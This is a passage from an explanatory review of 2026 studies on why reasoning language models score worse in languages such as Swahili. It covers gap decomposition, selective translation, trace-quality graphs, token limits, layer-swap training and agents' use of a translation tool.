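|---|---|
| Swahili, no intervention ($S_0$) | 29.3% |
| Swahili, answer read from the trace ($S_T$) | 31.7% |
| Swahili, English question supplied ($S_U$) | 88.0% |
| Swahili, both ($S_{UT}$) | 90.1% |
| English, no intervention (the best score) | 96.5% |

Swahili starts 67.2 points behind. The effect of each intervention depends a little on whether the other is in place, so Kang and colleagues average the two cases, which is a simple form of Shapley decomposition. The contributions of understanding and generation are

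$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(58.7 + 58.4) = 58.55$$

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_T - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_U)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2.4 + 2.1) = 2.25$$

and the remaining 6.4 points count as reasoning. Applying the same formulas to the model's other Swahili results gives similar shares, even on competition problems:

| Swahili, Qwen3-4B | Gap | Understanding | Reasoning | Generation |
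|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath, low | 67.2 points | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| Polymath, medium | 29.1 points | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| Polymath, high | 25.1 points | 86% | 13% | 2% |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 24.2 points | 85% | 13% | 2% |

Larger models read Swahili better, but they still gained a lot from the English question. On the easiest tier, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 61.3 to 93.3 per cent and Qwen3-14B's from 73.3 to 92.0 per cent.

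This is strong evidence that the models can solve most of these problems once they have them in English. It supports one part of the pivot account, that a language can map poorly onto the space where the model works. It doesn't show that English distorts anything, because the fix is to add English.

Any faults in the Swahili questions, which the original English would correct, can explain only a little of the gain. When the researchers instead supplied GPT-4.1's translations of the Swahili questions, Qwen3-4B still reached 85.3 per cent, so the Swahili text contained nearly everything the model needed.

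### What the small shares contain

The part assigned to reasoning includes anything the two interventions miss. On the easiest tier, Qwen3-4B scored 8.5 points lower in German than in English, and supplying the English question closed only about 2 points of that gap. The formulas assign the rest, nearly 80 per cent of the gap, to reasoning. But the model was then reading an English question and reasoning in English, as it does for English users, so it's unclear why its reasoning should be worse. Scoring problems or slight differences between the German and English questions could produce the same remainder.

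The generation share is low partly because poor understanding hides later losses. In Qwen3-1.7B, reading the answer from the trace added only 1.1 points in Swahili when the model had to understand the question by itself, because it seldom had a right answer to lose. With the English question supplied, the same step added 11.8 points, raising accuracy from 67.7 to 79.5 per cent. About one in seven of the right answers in the traces was missing from the final responses, even though the answers were numbers. Averaging the two cases reduces this loss to 8 per cent of the gap. Some of the losses may come from traces that never reached a final response. Even so, if a developer fixed this model's understanding of Swahili, the last stage would matter much more than the 8 per cent suggests.

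Measurement error can also be larger than the effect being measured. For gpt-oss-20b on the medium tier, reading answers from the trace lowered average accuracy from 65.6 to 60.3 per cent. Kang and colleagues inspected some of these cases and found correct answers that the scoring program had rejected because of their phrasing.

### Translating only the questions a model misreads

If misreading causes most failures, a translation should fix them, but translating every question wastes effort on those the model already understands. Kang and colleagues trained detectors on examples that the model got wrong by itself and right with the English question. One of the best was a small network that reads the last hidden state of the finished trace. When it signals a misreading, their method, Selective Translation, starts a new trace with an English translation by GPT-4.1. The results are for Qwen3-4B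 on the easiest tier:

| | No translation | Selective Translation | Every question translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten languages | 81.1% | 88.0% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 81.3% | 85.3% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 77.1% | 80.5% |
| Bengali | 83.2% | 86.7% | 90.4% |
| Questions translated | 0% | 19.3% | 100% |

Selective Translation achieves most of the gain of full translation while translating only a fifth of the questions. However, Swahili alone accounts for three quarters of the average gain, and the detector sent 86.4 per cent of the Swahili questions for translation. A rule that translated every Swahili and Telugu question and no others would also translate a fifth of the questions. Based on the scores in the table, it would average 87.8 per cent. On MMLU-ProX-Lite it would average 74.9 per cent, slightly better than Selective Translation's 74.3.

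The detector is more useful when nobody knows in advance which languages a model reads badly. It also worked better than simpler signals, such as the model's average confidence, in French, Marathi and Wolof, which were missing from the detector's training data. It works about as well on the first 4,096 tokens of a trace as on the whole trace.

Translating into Spanish, Arabic, Thai or Telugu instead of English helped less overall, and results were worse for less well-resourced languages. This confirms how much these models depend on English in the trace.

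### Answers that hardly need translating

Polymath's answers are mostly numbers and MMLU-ProX-Lite's are option letters, so the final response contains almost nothing to translate. The text around the answer can be in clumsy Swahili, or even in English, and a correct answer still scores. The design of these benchmarks therefore almost guarantees a small generation share.

The experiment can't refute a translation barrier for answers in words, such as the single-word translations that produced most of the barrier's failures. A suitable test would be to ask a model in Swahili which kind of rock a passage describes. If the model's English trace ended with "limestone", Swahili speakers could judge whether the final response named the same rock. The share of correct conclusions that didn't make it into the final response would measure the barrier directly. Supplying the question in English as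 well would keep misreadings of the Swahili from being counted.

*Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) studies systems that translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back, and it gives examples of how meaning can be lost in the final translation. In a Malay example, the English answer could mean either a calendar date or a food, as "date" can. A final translator given only the answer used the calendar meaning, while one also given the Malay question and the reasoning used the food meaning. Giving the final translator the original question can also correct earlier mistakes, such as when the English reasoning misidentified the Portuguese dish chanfana as Spanish.

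A reasoning model that writes its own response still has the question in its context, so it's less prone to this fault than a chain of separate translators. But a benchmark whose answers are numerals wouldn't detect the fault in either system, because a numeral has only one meaning.

Translating the question into English can also cause errors. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the question's original language, on grade-school mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models generally answered more questions correctly when they reasoned in English, and the advantage grew with the difficulty of the task. But sometimes a model mistranslated the question, an error it would have avoided by reasoning in the original language.

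Kang and colleagues' method would count such a case as a failure of understanding, because giving the model the correct English question would fix it. But here the model could work with the question as written and lost part of it by going through English, which is a different problem from being unable to read Swahili. These cases are closer to what the pivot account means by distortion than anything in the Swahili figures, but the understanding share doesn't separate the two problems.

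### When the working has to be in Swahili

By reasoning in English, Kang and colleagues' models avoided having to write their working in Swahili. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, kept the problem in English and changed only the language of the trace, by starting it with a sentence such as the Swahili for "I will start thinking in Swahili". They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on Polymath in 12 languages. For Qwen3-4B on the medium tier, the results were:

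| Language of the problem | Language of the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 53.6% |
| English | Another high-resource language | 44.5% |
| Swahili or Telugu | English | 29.2% |
| English | Swahili or Telugu | 2.0% |

Misreading can't explain the last line, because the model read the problem in its best language. It could write some mathematics in Swahili or Telugu, solving 62.4 per cent of the easiest problems that way, but the difficulty grows with the length of the solution.

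To find out what goes wrong, Zhang and colleagues compared each trace with a graph of the steps a solution needs. One model wrote five English solutions to each problem, and another turned each solution into a graph. The graph's nodes, called anchors, are quantities or equations, and its edges show which anchors depend on which. The second model then checked whether the trace correctly established each anchor.

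In one of their Swahili examples, the problem starts with 1,000 items. A quarter of them go to one place, and a third of the remainder go to another. The trace correctly computes 250 for the first place but never works out that 750 remain, and it takes a third of 250 instead. Consider a simplified graph with four anchors: the total of 1,000, the first 250, the remaining 750, and a third of that remainder. The trace established two of the four. Zhang and colleagues call this share anchor recall:

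$$\text{CAR} = \frac{\text{anchors correctly established}}{\text{anchors in the graph}} = \frac{2}{4}$$

The second measure is the share of dependencies for which the trace establishes both quantities in a workable order. In the simplified graph, the first 250 depends on the total, the remainder depends on both, and the last amount depends on the remainder. The trace preserved one of these four links, so it scores 0.25. A third measure is the share of relevant steps that are harmful, such as taking a third of the wrong number.

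| Qwen3-4B, medium tier | Anchors established | Dependencies preserved | Harmful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| English trace | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| French trace | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Telugu trace | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili trace | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The scores depend on a language model's ability to read bad Telugu, but human checks of 240 cases agreed closely with them. They show how a solution breaks down, but not why. The model reads back the trace as it writes it, so the trace is both output and input. If "the remainder" is missing from the Swahili, the model may have failed to compute it, failed to express it, or misread its own earlier sentence. The translation barrier could therefore operate at every step, but a graph of the written steps can't show whether the missing quantity was present in the hidden states.

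The researchers also tried to repair the traces. Loop-Retry checks the text partway through and starts again if the text has become repetitive. On the medium tier, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 4.8 to 35.2 per cent in Swahili, but only from 8.0 to 8.8 per cent in Telugu. The Swahili gain is hard to explain by a lucky second attempt, because picking the better of two complete attempts, with knowledge of the right answer, reached only 8.0 per cent. Giving the model a list of the problem's quantities and the formulas that relate them raised the Swahili score to 18.4 per cent, but this is weaker evidence about language because the list supplies part of the reasoning.

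The collapse in Swahili doesn't occur in every model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of open reasoning models on multiple-choice general knowledge questions. For the questions in Swahili, they first asked the models to reason in Swahili, but most models ignored this request. They then forced the models to use Swahili by supplying the opening sentence of the trace. The table includes three versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on other models. The percentages in brackets show how much of the trace was in Swahili.

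| Model | Asked to reason in Swahili | Forced to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 7B version | 21% (7%) | 4% (76%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% (2%) | 24% (96%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 32B version | 38% (40%) | 35% (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1, Llama 70B version | 63% (6%) | 62% (90%) |

The smallest of these models scored well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. The largest lost almost no accuracy. This result may not carry over to long solutions, because knowledge questions need less working than competition mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues found that larger models rely less on their traces.

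They also swapped traces between languages and found that, even with an identical trace, accuracy depended on the language of the question. The model's reading of the question therefore still affects the answer after the trace is complete.

### How a length limit changes the gap

Qwen3-4B solved 74.7 per cent of the medium tier in English in Kang and colleagues' tests, but only 53.6 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues set a lower limit on answer length. Kang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. In Zhang and colleagues' repair experiment, unrepaired answers in Swahili and Telugu averaged about 7,100 tokens, even though around half of the traces fell into loops, which normally run until they reach the limit. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the average would probably have been much higher.

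The same limit is tighter in some languages than in others. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Mind the Cap*, compared translated texts and found that Qwen3-8B needs 1.56 times as many tokens for German as for English, 1.94 times as many for Swahili and 2.55 times as many for Thai. They then tested the model on 250 grade-school problems in each language under a range of limits. In one condition it reasoned in the language of the problem, and in another it first translated the problem into English. If $B$ is the limit, $r$ the extra length a language needs and $\text{acc}$ the accuracy without translation, the effect of allowing for length is

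$$\Delta(B) = \text{acc}(rB) - \text{acc}(B)$$

At a limit of 256 tokens, the model solved 47.8 per cent of the Thai problems by translating first and only 6.2 per cent by reasoning in Thai. Raising the limit for Thai reasoning to 652 tokens, in proportion to the number of tokens Thai text takes, increased the share solved that way to 45.1 per cent and narrowed the gap from nearly 42 points to less than 3.

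Very tight token limits can reverse which method does better. At 128 tokens, reasoning in Swahili beat translating first by 8.7 to 0.6 per cent, probably because the translation used up most of the space. At 1,024 tokens, extra room made practically no difference in any of the three languages, but translating first still gave better results. The limit can therefore exaggerate or hide the gap, but it isn't the only cause.

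A limit of 1,024 tokens is more than enough for school arithmetic, but competition problems need far more, so their solutions may be cut short. This makes the 2.0 per cent figure for Swahili and Telugu traces a weaker measure of reasoning. A cut-off trace also loses its later anchors, which lowers two of the three graph measures. Truncation doesn't explain why 69 per cent of the Swahili steps were harmful, because those steps appear in the text the model wrote.

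### What more training changes

A model may reason badly in Swahili simply because it was trained on little Swahili reasoning. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base for each of five languages on about 10 billion tokens. Both versions learned from questions and answers in the language, but one learned to reason in it and the other to reason in English. Averaged over five tests, the versions that reasoned in the language scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower than those that reasoned in English.

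The researchers also gave the English versions of the tests to each model that reasons in its own language. Each model kept reasoning in that language, so the difference between its scores on the two versions measures how much its score drops when it has to read the question in that language instead of English.

| Language | Cost of reasoning in the language | Cost of reading the question in it |
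|---|---|---|
| French | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| German | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Spanish | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Chinese | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Swahili | 3.5 points | 5.5 points |

In Swahili, reading still causes a larger loss than reasoning, as Kang and colleagues also found, but the difference is much smaller than in their results. In the three European languages, reasoning causes the larger loss. Errors in the translated tests would add to the loss from reading, so the figures in the reading column may be somewhat too high.

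The Swahili average also combines very different results. On competition mathematics, the version that reasoned in Swahili scored 47.7 per cent, while the version that reasoned in English scored 59.7 per cent. On grade-school problems, the Swahili version did better, scoring 93.2 per cent against 89.7 per cent for the English version. Long solutions remain the main difficulty even after extensive training.

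Lasbordes and colleagues then looked for the remaining difference inside the models. Training had changed the weights in similar ways across languages in layers 13 to 22 of 36 (counting from 0), but in different ways in the early and late layers. They copied those middle layers from a model trained entirely in English into the French model. The French model kept reasoning in French, and its average rose from 72.4 to 74.7 per cent, close to the 75.0 of the version that reasons in English. Copying later layers switched the traces from French to another language. The same method closed 60 per cent of the gap in Swahili and all of it in Spanish, but only 27 per cent in Chinese, where they had to copy fewer layers to keep the traces in Chinese.

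Middle layers from the German or Chinese model did not improve the French one. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that English training works better because the middle of the network already leans towards English. The training text could also explain the difference, because the English model was trained on original solutions, while the others were trained on solutions machine-translated in separate pieces, which made them somewhat less coherent. Training an English model on solutions translated into English from another language would help distinguish between these explanations.

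Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, controlled the content of the training solutions more closely. They took about 7,200 English solutions to grade-school problems and made two further versions of each, one translated into Korean, Chinese or German and one mostly in English with key terms in the other language. The questions and answers were always in the other language. After training on each version, Qwen3-4B-Base had these scores on Polymath's medium tier:

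| Training solutions | Korean | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.2% | 44.4% | 32.0% |
| Translated | 25.6% | 35.2% | 32.4% |
| Mixed | 40.8% | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Since the questions were the same in each column, the large differences in Korean and Chinese arise after the model has read the question. In German, the reasoning language made little difference, even though one model reasoned in English and another mostly in German. A second model, Gemma-3-4B, showed no clear differences. Five of the study's 36 comparisons were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance. All five were in Qwen and against the translated solutions. The Qwen models trained on mixed solutions didn't learn a lasting mixture, and on the medium tier they wrote 99 per cent of their prose in English.

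### When a model can call a translator

An agent works through a task by calling tools, and when the task is in another language, one of those tools can be a translator. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) tested eight models in 41 languages to see whether they choose the same sequence of tools when the language of a task changes. The four models in the main comparison have from 24 billion to several hundred billion parameters, so some are much larger than those in most of the other experiments.

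A model may choose different tools even when it gets the same task twice in one language. The researchers therefore divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in the same language:

$$\tilde{I} = \frac{I_{\text{cross}}}{I_{\text{within}}}$$

With random sampling switched off, this ratio was 0.71 to 0.73 in all four models. On tasks from public benchmarks, the models called translation more often than any other tool, and about 99 per cent of the characters in their written reasoning were plain Latin, even for tasks in scripts such as Devanagari or Tamil.

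Mukherjee and colleagues then either removed the translation tool or required the models to call it first on every task in another language. The last two columns give the number of benchmarks, out of six, where agreement changed as predicted after the researchers controlled for sequence length. The predicted change was a fall when the tool was removed and a rise when it was required.

| Model | Already translated first | Tool removed | Tool required |
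|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Shorter sequences look more alike, so agreement has to be corrected for length. Before correction, removing the tool seemed to increase agreement in every model. After two different length corrections, the evidence for harm is still mixed. Pooled agreement for Llama and Qwen rose under one correction and fell under the other, and only Gemma's fell under both.

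Requiring models to translate first helped most where they had seldom done so, as the researchers had predicted before testing the last two models. Part of that effect would appear even if translating didn't help. If a model starts with different tools in Hindi and Tamil, forcing it to start with the translator in both makes its first steps match.

The researchers also recorded each tool call without running it, so a model that called the translator received no translation. Agreement between runs doesn't measure accuracy, since two runs can take the same steps to a wrong answer. The experiment shows that these models plan around English, but not that they need a translation to solve the task. Running a real translator and scoring the answers with and without it would test whether they do.

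Even when Mukherjee and colleagues told Gemma and Sarvam-M to write their reasoning in the language of the task, each did so in fewer than 1 per cent of the runs where the task was in a non-Latin script.
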